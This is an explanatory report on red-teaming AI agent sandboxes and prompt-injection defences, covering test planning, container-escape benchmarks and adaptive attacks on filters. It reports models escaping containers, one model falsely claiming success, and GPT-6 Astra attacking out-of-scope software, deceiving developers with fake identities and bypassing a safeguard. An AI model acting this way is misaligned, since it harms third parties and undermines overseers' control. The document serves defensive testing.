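The same reasoning applies to input filters and approval classifiers. The team switches them off to test the safeguards behind them, then adds them back to measure what each contributes. Belio did roughly this over three rounds of 91 prompts. The first round had no controls, the second ran tools in a separate container with a network rule, and the third added a prompt-injection classifier. The classifier stopped encoded instructions that had got through 11% of the time in the second round. It didn't stop a plain request to read a system file and send it out, because the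 wording didn't look like an injection.

Removing a model's refusals can degrade its reasoning. The attacker may then be less capable than the agent the operator plans to use, which would make the safeguard look better than it is. A skilled person working directly in the container avoids this problem, as does the strongest available model if it will accept an authorised task. It is probably safest to use more than one kind of attacker.

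### Permission and scope

The team needs written permission before it attacks anything. NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines the term as detailed guidelines and constraints, set before the test, that authorize the team to carry out defined activities without further permission. These rules usually cover the targets, the permitted methods, the hours and the people to call when something goes wrong.

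Only the owner of a system can give this permission. NIST tells testers to check that every public address on their target list belongs to the organisation. The purchasing pipeline probably includes a rented mail service, a cloud host and a model provider, and the department can't authorise attacks on any of them. For each one, the department has to get the provider's consent or replace the service with a stand-in.

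When the attacker is a model, every exclusion that protects someone else's system needs a technical block as well as a written rule. A professional tester who reads that the mail service is out of scope will leave it alone, but a model may forget the instruction, misread it, or use the service anyway because it is the easiest way forward.

Each exclusion should also narrow the claim. If the testers may not try to deceive the clerk, the result can't support a claim that depends on the clerk rejecting bad requests.

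The organisers must also decide whether to tell the company's IT staff about the test. Radack describes overt tests, which staff know about, as cheaper and less risky. Covert tests, which only upper management knows about, give a better picture of everyday security and show how staff respond. An overt test is usually enough to check a claim about a container and its network rule. If the team finds a real intrusion during the test, it should report it through the company's normal procedure.

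### A replica inside a second boundary

NIST says that skilled testers can reduce the risk of damage but not eliminate it, and suggests testing a non-production copy of the system when a test might expose personal data or take the system down. Weissman also recommends a stand-alone copy, partly because a successful attack can have unpredictable effects. He adds that the vendor must not change that copy during the test, even to repair it, because the findings would then no longer apply to a single system.

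The purchasing department could build its replica from the same configuration files as the live system, but with invented prices, orders and passwords. NIST warns that test and production environments usually differ, and that those differences can hide vulnerabilities. The team should list the differences it knows about.

The replica then goes inside another sandbox. In Marchand and colleagues' benchmark, the container under test ran inside a virtual machine, and the software that managed the evaluation ran outside both. A model that escaped from the container was still inside the virtual machine, cut off from the real host.

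This outer boundary matters more when the team has removed the model's refusals. In normal use, a sandbox is a second line of defence behind a model that will decline many harmful requests. In the test, the attacker declines nothing, and the team expects that the inner boundary may break. If it does, only the outer boundary keeps the attacker from reaching the rest of the network.

Marchand and colleagues left the container connected to the internet, and one model used the connection to download material for an escape route the designers hadn't intended. An operator testing with a refusal-free model should remove the connection and put stand-ins inside the outer boundary: a simulated outside website, a simulated outside name server, and a mailbox that represents a competitor's. If the agent reaches any of them, it disproves the containment claim without contacting a real company.

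An open model can run inside the outer boundary, but a commercial one usually can't, so the harness has to stay outside, send commands into the container and bring the results back. The container then doesn't need its own connection to the model, but the harness becomes part of the outer boundary, and the team has to test it as part of that boundary.

### Checking the outer boundary first

Before any agent runs, a tester should start where an escaped agent would be, with administrator rights in the outer layer, and try to reach the company network, the real internet and the machine underneath. Every attempt should fail. The tester should also look for default passwords, open management services and credentials left over from setting up the test.

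Such leftovers affected Marchand and colleagues' benchmark during development. Models found four unintended ways to reach the goal, two of which used default logins in the virtual machine. These shortcuts distorted the results because models were scored as successful without exploiting the container weakness under test. The team changed the logins and checked the records of successful runs for other shortcuts. A similar oversight in a test environment's connections to outside systems can harm other people, as it did when a misconfigured environment let Anthropic's models reach real systems.

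Building the two boundaries with different technologies also helps. If both are containers that share a kernel, a single kernel flaw could compromise both.

### Markers and positive controls

The team needs an unambiguous way to score each attempt, usually a harmless marker such as a random string in a file that the agent can't read if the claim is true. Marchand and colleagues put theirs in the virtual machine's file system and counted a run as successful only if the model submitted the exact string. This guarded against false reports of success, which DeepSeek-R1 made in 86.7% of the runs it failed.

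To test a claim about outgoing data, the team hides the marker among the invented past orders. A breach occurs if the marker reaches one of the stand-ins. Each run needs a new string so that a copy left by an earlier run isn't mistaken for a new breach.

Weissman objected to dummy targets because a hunt for "booty" makes testers spend time debugging a break-in when they could be finding more flaws. He drew this conclusion from a test in the early 1980s, when a government agency gave a penetration team a week to reach a dummy file on a system that the agency considered well protected. The testers had effective control of the operating system within an hour, but a mistake in their own patch sent a terminal into an endless printing loop, which they had to fix from another terminal while an agency official watched. The objection is fair for human testers, who should report every unspecified capability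 they find, whether or not it leads to the marker. Hundreds of automated runs still need a score that a program can check, so the marker is worth keeping for those.

A clean result can also mean the test was incapable of finding anything. Positive controls guard against this. The simplest kind checks the equipment. The team opens a known route, sends the marker along it and confirms that the recorder registers a breach. Marchand and colleagues wrote a working solution for each of their tasks and ran it to prove the task was solvable and the scoring worked.

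A harder control checks whether the attackers are skilled enough for the test. Someone outside the test team plants a weakness in a separate copy of the replica, and the attackers work on that copy under the same budget without knowing where the weakness is. If they miss it, their failure to break the real configuration is poor evidence that the configuration is sound. The planted weakness should be about as subtle as the flaws the operator is worried about, because finding an obvious flaw doesn't show that the attackers can find subtle ones.

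Belio's round without controls served a similar purpose. Attacks aimed at credentials succeeded 50% to 67% of the time, so their fall to 0% in the next round was plausibly due to the separate container, since the attacks had already been shown to work. However, he added the container and the network rule together, so he had to infer from how they work which one had stopped which attacks. He also used an average of only about six prompts for each of his 15 types of attack, so the percentages are rough.

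### Stopping rules and live monitoring

According to Weissman, a test can end when the team has found a set number of flaws, spent a set time, reached a dummy target, violated the policy sufficiently or run out of money. In practice, tests usually end because the money runs out. The organisers need to choose the stopping rule beforehand, because an operator who decides during the test can stop when the results look good. They should also decide whether a first breach ends the test. One breach disproves the claim being tested, but a team that continues may find other flaws that would remain after the first was repaired.

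The test plan needs separate rules for safety. NIST notes that a team can design a test to stop just before an action that would cause damage. A human tester can pause there and ask, but an agent may issue its next command within seconds, so the plan should include an automatic stop, such as cutting the virtual machine's network and suspending the run at the first attempt to send traffic across the outer boundary. A named person should also watch the test and have the authority to end it without consulting anyone.

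The monitor has to run where the agent can't alter it, and it must not make up for failures of the safeguard under test. If the containment claim doesn't rely on someone watching, the monitor should let the inner boundary fail and intervene only at the outer boundary or when damage is likely.

### Recording, repairing and retesting

For every attempt, the team records the versions of the model, harness and configuration, what the attacker tried, and which component stopped it. Recording only "no breach" would not show whether a network rule dropped the connection, the attacker gave up, or the environment crashed. In Marchand and colleagues' later, longer runs, the sandbox had become unresponsive in all 14 of Claude Mythos Preview's failures. They counted these as failures because a crash in real use would draw attention and end the agent's work. An operator testing a containment claim would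 do better to report crashes separately, since the next attempt might succeed if the sandbox stays up.

According to the lecture slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025), the value of a penetration study lies in its documentation and conclusions, not in whether the break-in succeeded. The third step of the flaw hypothesis method, which looks for other instances of a flaw already found, adds to those conclusions. Weissman describes a test of an IBM operating system in which the team traced a simple coding error to a shared piece of library code, and then found the same error in several other places. If the purchasing team discovers that the mirror will fetch an address chosen by the agent, the team should look for every other component that fetches things on request. The mailbox tool, for example, might load images from links in messages.

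The system's owner then makes the repair in a new version, not the frozen copy, and the team attacks again, because an obvious repair can be wrong. Belio found that his sandbox could send data out through name lookups, which his network rule allowed to any destination. Restricting lookups to the published address of the cluster's own name server didn't work, because the platform translates that address before it applies the rule. Identifying the name server by its label fixed the problem. The retest should also include ordinary work, since a rule that blocks every lookup would stop the attack but also prevent the agent from working.

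Finally, the team turns each finding into a regression test, a small check that runs again after every change. For a structural safeguard, the check often needs no model. A short program in the container attempts the forbidden connection, and the check passes if the connection fails. These tests need few resources, so the team can run them daily. They only detect known flaws, so fresh attacks are still necessary. NIST thought an annual penetration test might be sufficient for an organisation's network, with lighter checks in between. For an agent whose model may change several times a year, a yearly attack is probably too infrequent.

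### The AI Security Institute's five principles

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers the larger process to which such a test belongs. The institute wrote it for developers who want to prevent people from misusing their models, and recommends five steps:

1. State the requirements. The developer turns a policy such as "users may not use the model for cyberattacks" into a requirement that the safeguards prevent it, and adds the attackers and assumptions considered.
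2. Establish a safeguards plan. This describes the safeguards that stop harmful behaviour in the system, those that keep bad actors from getting access at all, and those that maintain the protection over time.
3. Document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. It can include red-teaming, tests on existing sets of prompts and automated attacks, with third parties either gathering the evidence or assessing it.
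4. Plan regular reassessment, because new attacks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify the claim, and preferably share that justification with outsiders for criticism.

The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, includes a template of questions for developers. The order of the steps works just as well for agents, but several steps need different content.

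In a chat product the attacker is the user, but an agent's user may be the victim. The requirements therefore have to cover threats from the supplier whose text the agent reads and from the agent itself when it overreaches. Vetting users does little against either threat. The closest equivalent to vetting is controlling who can supply text to the agent and which credentials the agent holds.

An evaluator can judge whether a chat model's answer is harmful by reading it, but an agent's answer may describe an action that never happened or omit one that did. The evaluator therefore has to inspect the mailbox, the file system and the receiving machines. A fixed set of hostile prompts can't test a network rule unless the agent acts on them in a working pipeline.

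Evaluators have to reassess the safeguards when the pipeline changes, as well as when new ways of persuading a model appear. Testing an agent is also dangerous in itself, because a successful attack may leave a program running on someone else's computer, whereas one on a chat model usually produces only unpleasant text. An agent evaluation therefore needs an outer boundary, and the institute's five steps include nothing equivalent.

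### What the bounds cost

Each rule of engagement excludes something a real attacker might do, such as bribing a clerk, attacking the mail provider or waiting a year for a new flaw. Critics can object to this, but each rule also benefits the operator.

| Bound | Cost in realism | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Replica with invented data | Differences from the live system may hide flaws | Real orders and passwords stay out of danger |
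| Stand-ins instead of the internet | Flaws in real outside services go untested | An escaped agent reaches nobody |
| Start inside the container | The result doesn't show how hard it is to hijack the agent | Every attempt tests the boundary |
| No deception of staff, no attacks on suppliers | Attackers can use both | The test stays within the operator's authority |
| Fixed budget | A more patient attacker may succeed | Teams can compare rounds |
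| Frozen version | The live system goes on changing | Other people can repeat the test |

The objection would be decisive against a claim that nobody could ever break the safeguard, but it has much less force if the operator's claim has the same limits as the test. Some of those limits also make the test attack harsher than a real one would usually be, since few suppliers start with administrator rights, the network diagrams and a model that never refuses.

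Operators can easily recover some of the lost realism. They can run the harmless regression tests in the live container, where differences between the replica and the real system would show up, and they can test staff separately with management's consent. The tests would still miss unknown flaws that an attacker with more time or talent would find. Weissman claimed only that penetration testing puts a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an attacker would need. Removing the test's limits wouldn't solve this, because the team would still run out of time eventually. It would also make the test impossible to repeat.

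### A test plan for the purchasing agent

The following plan fits on about one page. Its numbers are illustrative, like those in the claim it tests.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | Code in the container cannot exchange data with any machine outside the company. This holds against a supplier who knows the design and can send 200 emails, and against the agent when its task is impossible. |
| Refuted if | A marker, connection or name lookup from the pipeline arrives at any stand-in for an outside machine, or a marker placed on a stand-in appears in the container. |
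| Attackers | Two testers with administrator rights in the container and all design documents, for 80 hours in total. A refusal-free model that receives 200 hostile emails through the mailbox tool, one run each. The production model on 50 impossible tasks. |
| Token limit | The same for every model run, stated in the report. |
| Authority | The heads of purchasing and IT sign the rules of engagement. IT staff know the dates. |
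| Out of scope | The real mail service, cloud host and model provider; deception of staff; hardware side channels. Technical blocks protect the outside services. |
| Replica | Current harness, mirror and network configuration, frozen, with invented orders and passwords. It runs in a virtual machine with no route to the company network or the internet. The refusal-free model runs inside too. The production model's harness stays outside and can only pass commands in and results out. |
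| Outer boundary | Before the first run, a tester with administrator rights in the virtual machine tries for one day to get out, and another attacks the harness connection. Any success postpones the test. |
| Markers | New random strings for every run: one among the past orders, one on each stand-in. |
| Positive controls | A script sends a marker along an open route to check each recorder. A colleague plants one flaw in a second replica: either an extra permitted address or a mirror that fetches any address. Each group of attackers gets the same budget there. If a group misses the flaw, the team treats that group's clean result as inconclusive. |
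| Filters | Mail filter and approval classifier off for the main test. The team repeats any successful attack with them on. |
| Stopping rules | The test ends when the budget runs out, even after a breach. Traffic at the outer boundary suspends it automatically. The duty officer can stop it at any time. |
| Records | Versions, commands, network traffic and the component that stopped each attempt. Crashes, refusals and abandoned runs counted separately. |
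| Follow-up | The owner repairs each flaw in a new version, the team retests it along with ordinary purchasing work, and a regression test for it runs daily in the live container. |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or on any change to the model, harness or mirror configuration. |

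## Laboratory tests of sandboxes

Marchand and colleagues built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark for container escapes, at the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute. In each attempt, a language model works inside a container with a known weakness and tries to read a file on the host. The published results cover 14 models and 1,253 attempts.

### Eighteen planted weaknesses

The benchmark's 18 tasks cover three layers of the software that runs containers.

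| Layer | What it does | Tasks | Weaknesses planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Manages containers across machines | 4 | Overgenerous permissions, flaws in management tools |
| Runtime | Starts containers and sets their privileges | 8 | Excess privileges, exposed controls, flaws in the program that starts containers |
| Kernel | Handles system calls from every container on the host | 6 | Kernel flaws, processes that can see outside their container |

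Eight tasks each contain a configuration mistake, such as a container with far more privileges than it needs. The other ten each contain a published software flaw, with official identifiers dating from 2016 to 2024. All the weaknesses chosen already had working public exploits, so no task required a model to discover a new weakness. The tasks exclude application flaws, which depend on what an operator installs.

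An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist in container escapes would need, from under ten minutes at level 1 to an hour or two at level 5. Two more experts rated the tasks independently. One agreed with the first expert on 11 of the 18 tasks and the other on 10, and no two experts differed by more than two levels on any task. The levels are a reasonable rough guide, but a one-level difference means little.

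Each model attempted every task five times. The limit was 2.5 million tokens per run for the nine models in the first round and 100 million for the five tested later. The team told each model in the system prompt that it was helping an ethical security company and could do anything necessary to complete the challenge.

### How often the models escaped

In the first round, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the results don't show which model is better at escaping. Smaller models escaped much less often, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 18% and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at 16%.

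Success rates fell steeply as tasks got harder. The large models usually succeeded at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs, and none of the nine first-round models succeeded at levels 4 or 5. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and a benchmark with a larger share of hard ones would have given the same models lower scores. Six of the 18 tasks here are at the two easiest levels and five are at the two hardest.

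The 49% for Opus 4.5 is the share of runs that succeeded. The paper also gives a figure of 56% for the model but doesn't define it. This is probably the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, because ten tasks out of 18 would come to 56%, and the paper compares the number with a result of that kind for Claude Mythos Preview.

If that reading is right, Opus 4.5's failures were concentrated in particular tasks. If it had had a 40% chance per run on every level 3 task, its chance of solving each one at least once in five runs would have been 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and it should have solved six or seven of the seven. But the total of ten solved tasks includes the six easier ones, so it can include only about four from level 3. Opus 4.5 could apparently exploit some weaknesses fairly reliably and others hardly at all, so its average success rate is a poor guide to whether it could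 exploit any one weakness in a real container.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than five months after it released Opus 4.5. Mythos solved every task at least once and succeeded in 76 of its 90 runs, or about 84%.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit per run | 2.5 million | 100 million |
| Runs that succeeded | 49% | About 84% |
| Tasks solved at least once | Probably 56% | 100% |
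| Failed runs in which the sandbox crashed | None | 14 of 14 |

Comparing the 49% with the 100% would exaggerate the improvement, because the two figures count different things.

### Larger budgets

In the first round, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Mythos had 40 times the budget of Opus 4.5, so some of its lead probably comes from the extra tokens. UK AISI reports a similar effect in its other agent evaluations, where raising the limit on computing power changed how fast AI appeared to be improving.

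The trend is an average over very different tasks. On some tasks, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, as if the model had to complete a minimum amount of work. On others, token use varied widely, which Marchand and colleagues take as a sign that several short attempts might work better than one long one. A limit on tokens per run gives little protection against weaknesses of this second kind if the agent can be restarted.

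In the runs with hints, the prompt revealed the weakness, so the models only had to exploit it. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both did much better with the hint, so finding the weakness was probably what held them back early on. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Keeping a configuration secret may therefore slow some models down, but an operator shouldn't rely on it.

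### Escape routes the designers missed

Besides the two unintended routes through default logins, models found two through kernel flaws. To plant an old flaw, the team had to install an old kernel, and old kernels contain other flaws. In one task, Opus 4.5 identified the kernel version and used a flaw from 2016 instead of the planted one from 2017.

The designers were specialists who knew which vulnerabilities they had planted, but they still left four unintended ways to reach the goal. AISI's own summary of the work, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, also concludes that gaps get into container setups easily. A purchasing department with one part-time administrator will probably leave more gaps.

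Because a model can reach the file by an unintended route, a success doesn't show how it got there, and someone has to read the transcript of the run to find out. Marchand's team used a language model to read some of the transcripts, but it refused to classify certain ones because of their content. Refusals can therefore interfere with checking a test as well as running it.

### Crashed sandboxes

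Crashes appeared only in the later runs with 100 million tokens. They accounted for all 14 failures by Mythos, 20 of 31 by Claude Opus 4.6, 19 of 30 by GPT-5.4 Pro and 15 of 32 by GPT-5.5. In each case the model broke its own environment while trying a destructive exploit, typically about a tenth of the way through the run, and had no working tools for the rest.

Counting these runs as failures probably understates what the models can do. Success on the harder tasks stopped rising as the budget increased, but Marchand and colleagues attribute this largely to the crashes and call the result inconclusive.

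A crash can itself be a containment failure. The team found 75 crashes across the newer models, and in 18 of them the whole virtual machine, which stood in for the host, stopped responding. If the purchasing agent crashed its real host, it would disrupt every other program running there without reading any protected files. A test that checks only for a secret string would record this as a success for the sandbox. An operator whose claim covers damage as well as leaks should monitor whether the host is still working.

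### What planted weaknesses cannot show

Every task in SandboxEscapeBench contains a weakness, so the benchmark measures how often a model escapes from a container that is already faulty. It has no comparison task with a fully patched, correctly configured container. The paper recommends that developers treat ordinary Docker containers as insufficient by default, but this advice also depends on such faults being common in practice.

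The premise is plausible, since AISI notes that the easier mistakes readily arise in developer tools and hastily built prototypes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends at minimum a virtual machine with a container inside it. Still, the experiment gives no estimate of how often a model would break out of a container without a known fault.

Some successes may also come from memory. The planted flaws are public, and a model that used one of the unintended routes had evidently memorised where to find a published default key. Partly for this reason, the institute keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations. Every breakout in the first round used an already disclosed weakness, so those results do not show whether a model can find new ones.

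The benchmark has no defender, so the models look more dangerous than they would be in a closely watched company, where a security team might notice an agent probing the kernel or crashing containers. But the agents were also fairly simple, and Marchand and colleagues expect that persistent memory, web search or better planning tools could raise their success rates.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether data can leave through a permitted service, such as the purchasing agent's package mirror.

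A department planning its own test may find SandboxEscapeBench most useful as a set of positive controls. The team could first run its attacking model on the benchmark to check that the model can exploit known faults.

### Testing the environment itself

SandboxEval, another benchmark, instead tests the environment where untrusted code runs. According to Rashidi, it looks for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access while an open-source framework for AI safety tests runs code written by a model. A test like this can find faults in a particular environment without a skilled attacker, but it can't show what a skilled attacker would do with them. UK AISI has combined the two approaches by having frontier models search its own research platform for misconfigurations.

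An operator choosing between a container and a microVM would want both tested against the same attackers, but Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. One design in Rashidi's survey makes an agent's actions reversible and reportedly intercepted 100% of high-risk commands, but only in its developers' own evaluation.

Marchand and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which the kernel's extra security mechanisms blocked 67.57% of attacks that tried to gain higher privileges, while the basic separation between containers blocked only 21.62%. They also cite work from 2023 showing that attackers can sometimes get around a microVM through operations that it forwards to the host. Neither study measured what today's models can do.

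### Hardened targets with no planted flaw

Some of the 2026 tests address more directly whether models can break a boundary that nobody has deliberately weakened, although the targets aren't agent sandboxes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra built an attack that escaped a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host. The model also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user to full administrator. Both results are OpenAI's own. A browser's sandbox differs from a container, but both are used to confine untrusted code.

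The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave Astra 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and a browser's JavaScript engine, among other targets. The browser's content sandbox was off in that test, so the JavaScript engine flaw wouldn't have been enough for a full attack on an ordinary browser.

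Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges, and Irregular reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the browser and operating system, though the two companies may have used different targets, budgets or definitions of "hardened". Irregular's difficulty ratings should also be read with some caution because they are predictions. Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard but only 30% of those rated medium.

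In December 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped the institute harden the network, and the NCSC helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, at a cost of $168.

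The institute had not planted a route for the attack, but a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The institute had also turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and nobody was responding to alerts, so the result is a poor estimate of the risk to a well-defended company. The router mistake does show that a configuration error can survive expert review, as one did in SandboxEscapeBench.

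### Ability and inclination

In all these tests, the model was instructed to attack, so the results measure what it can do when it tries. An operator also needs to know how often the model tries without being asked or after being told not to.

A single score can mix a model's ability to escape with its willingness to try. In SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs, far less often than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that newer training might have weakened its skills as an agent, but refusals are another possible explanation. According to their appendix, about 46% of GPT-5.2's runs contained wording that resembled a refusal, often because there was no proof of authorisation, and such refusals explain a large share of the failures among the affected GPT models. The 27% is therefore better read as a lower limit on GPT-5.2's ability to escape.

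A test of inclination gives the model a legitimate task, leaves open a forbidden way to complete it, and counts how often the model takes it. Anthropic's Siren test did this with deliberately weakened sandboxes. The AI Security Institute looked for similar behaviour in its cybersecurity evaluations, defining cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model cheated or tried to at least some of the time, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing so in 12.6% of tests. A study in Rashidi's survey found that agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. These percentages aren't comparable because each study counted a different kind of behaviour.

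### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated internet

In September 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems outside its assignment. In an earlier cybersecurity test by the institute, an agent had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. This time, the institute tested a pre-release version of Astra and simulated everything the model could reach.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had a security test to carry out but could also attack software outside the test's scope. The researchers counted how often each model completed a supply chain attack, which means compromising software that other people install to reach their systems. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers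 and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Several conditions affect how far these rates apply elsewhere:

- The institute had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity.
- Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked.
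- The institute later changed the instructions to restrict the test to named components of the local environment. Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally.
- Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently because of them. The institute considers this the main limitation.

The automated reply makes the result harder to interpret. A person who asked before attacking a stranger's software and was told to use their judgement would still have no right to attack it. But an agent that asks first is easier to stop than one that doesn't, provided that someone answers. In the purchasing department, a clear refusal from the clerk might have prevented some of these attacks. A harness that automatically tells the agent to carry on would remove that chance.

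The rates also depend on ability, because only completed attacks count. GPT-5.6 Sol might have completed fewer attacks partly because it was less skilled. Skill can't fully explain the difference, though, since the institute also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

OpenAI, by contrast, claims that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and cites a simulation of tasks from internal use of its coding agent, Codex. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security vendor Socket, reports that Astra's actions led to 34 flags at severity three or higher in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 flags for Sol. Astra's flagged actions included changing a deployment script to bypass a safeguard and using a service's credential to read Slack messages.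 Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials.

Both findings can be true, because the two tests gave the model different kinds of work. OpenAI simulated its employees' everyday coding, where most tasks probably offer little reason to attack anyone. The institute ran a security test, where the model's job included attacking some systems but not others. An operator should give more weight to the test that more closely resembles the agent's actual work. For the purchasing agent, that is OpenAI's test, although a long run of impossible tasks might bring out behaviour that ordinary work doesn't.

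### How a production harness changes the risk

The software around a model can also change how often it tries to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI has found that its production harness and system prompt can cut such attempts more than 100-fold. This result applies to agents running with that harness and prompt, so a company that builds its own harness can't assume the same benefit. The figure is also a best case, and the average reduction may be smaller.

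In a simple model, the chance of an escape depends on both the agent's inclination to look for a way out and its ability to find one. Let w be the chance that the sandbox has a usable weakness, a the chance that the agent looks for a way out in each run, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds if the weakness exists. If the runs are independent and nobody repairs the weakness, the chance of at least one escape in n runs is w × (1 − (1 − as)ⁿ).

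Suppose the chance that the sandbox has a weakness, w, is 5%, the agent looks for a way out once in 1,000 runs, and it always succeeds when there is a weakness. After 10,000 runs, the chance of an escape is almost 5%. If a better harness makes attempts 100 times rarer, the chance falls to about 0.5%, but it rises to nearly 5% after half a million runs. Making the agent less inclined to look for a way out gives the operator more time to find the weakness, but only a repair or a stronger boundary reduces w.

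The calculation also assumes the agent acts on its own. If a supplier hijacks the agent, the supplier decides when it attacks, and *a* could rise from one in 1,000 to nearly one. In that case, a low rate of spontaneous attempts, measured with an honest user and harmless documents, offers little reassurance.

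## Tests of safeguards against hijacked agents

An operator whose agent reads messages from strangers needs to know how often hidden instructions can turn the agent against its user, and how much each safeguard helps. Researchers measure this with hijacking tests, in which they plant instructions in material the agent will read and count how often it follows them.

### A user task, a planted instruction and two scores

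Most hijacking tests follow the pattern of AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one of AgentDojo's banking cases, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The testers have altered the file so that it directs money to an attacker's account, and paying that account is the forbidden action. The agent reads the file and calls a simulated payment tool, and a program then checks what the agent did.

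According to Narisetty and colleagues, AgentDojo combines 97 user tasks with various attackers' goals to give 629 cases. The cases cover banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. Testers report the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the forbidden action. They also report the share of user tasks that the agent completes, usually both with and without an attack.

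In the purchasing department, the user task would be the clerk's request for a price table. The planted instruction would be in a supplier's spreadsheet, and the forbidden action would be emailing past orders to an outside address. The testers would look for the orders in a stand-in mailbox and check the prices in the clerk's table.

Neither score means much alone, because an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. AgentDyn, a later benchmark with more open-ended tasks, recorded no successful attacks on agents protected by CaMeL, but those agents also completed none of their users' tasks.

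Testers also need a run without the safeguard, because a low attack success rate may be due to the model. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no safeguard, so almost any safeguard added to that model would appear to work. Attacks can also fail because the model is weak. In Narisetty and colleagues' study, attacks on a small model's office-work tasks never succeeded, with or without a safeguard. In one run that the team inspected, the model read the planted text in a calendar entry, ignored it and answered the user's question. The model could achieve only three of the six attack goals even when the team asked for them directly.

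### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed, hand-written block of text that gives the AI assistant orders, addressing it directly. A filter can learn to detect that style without detecting other attacks. PIGuard, a small classifier that removes suspicious sentences from whatever the agent reads, cut the standard attack's success rate to zero on all five models that Ma and colleagues tested in their main experiments. When they used a version of the attack that changed in response to failure, it succeeded in 28.0% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, one of the five models.

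Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, where many defences against doctored images did well against fixed attacks but failed once someone adapted the attack to them. In 2020, researchers broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, showed the same problem in agents in January 2025. It tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that red-teamers developed for the test succeeded 81% of the time. Making 25 attempts raised the average success rate across five attacker goals from 57% to 80%. These figures describe a single model that developers have long since replaced, but they show how much a result can depend on who wrote the attack.

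### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, sorted them into four classes:

- Prompting defences mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request, so that the model keeps to its task.
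- Training defences teach the model to resist examples of attacks.
- Filters use a separate model to detect malicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON concludes that the material it read must have caused the call.

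The team chose one of several kinds of attack for each defence. One was an automated search in which a language model revised its attempts, using up to 800 queries per case. Another used a model that learned to attack by trial and error, with 32 sessions of five attempts per example. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Eight of the 12 defences faced attacks in AgentDojo, where the agents had tools. The other four protected models against requests for harmful text or against injections in tasks without tools, so their failures say less about containment. The automated search used 80 AgentDojo cases. These are the results for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

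| Defence | Class | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
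| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 58% |

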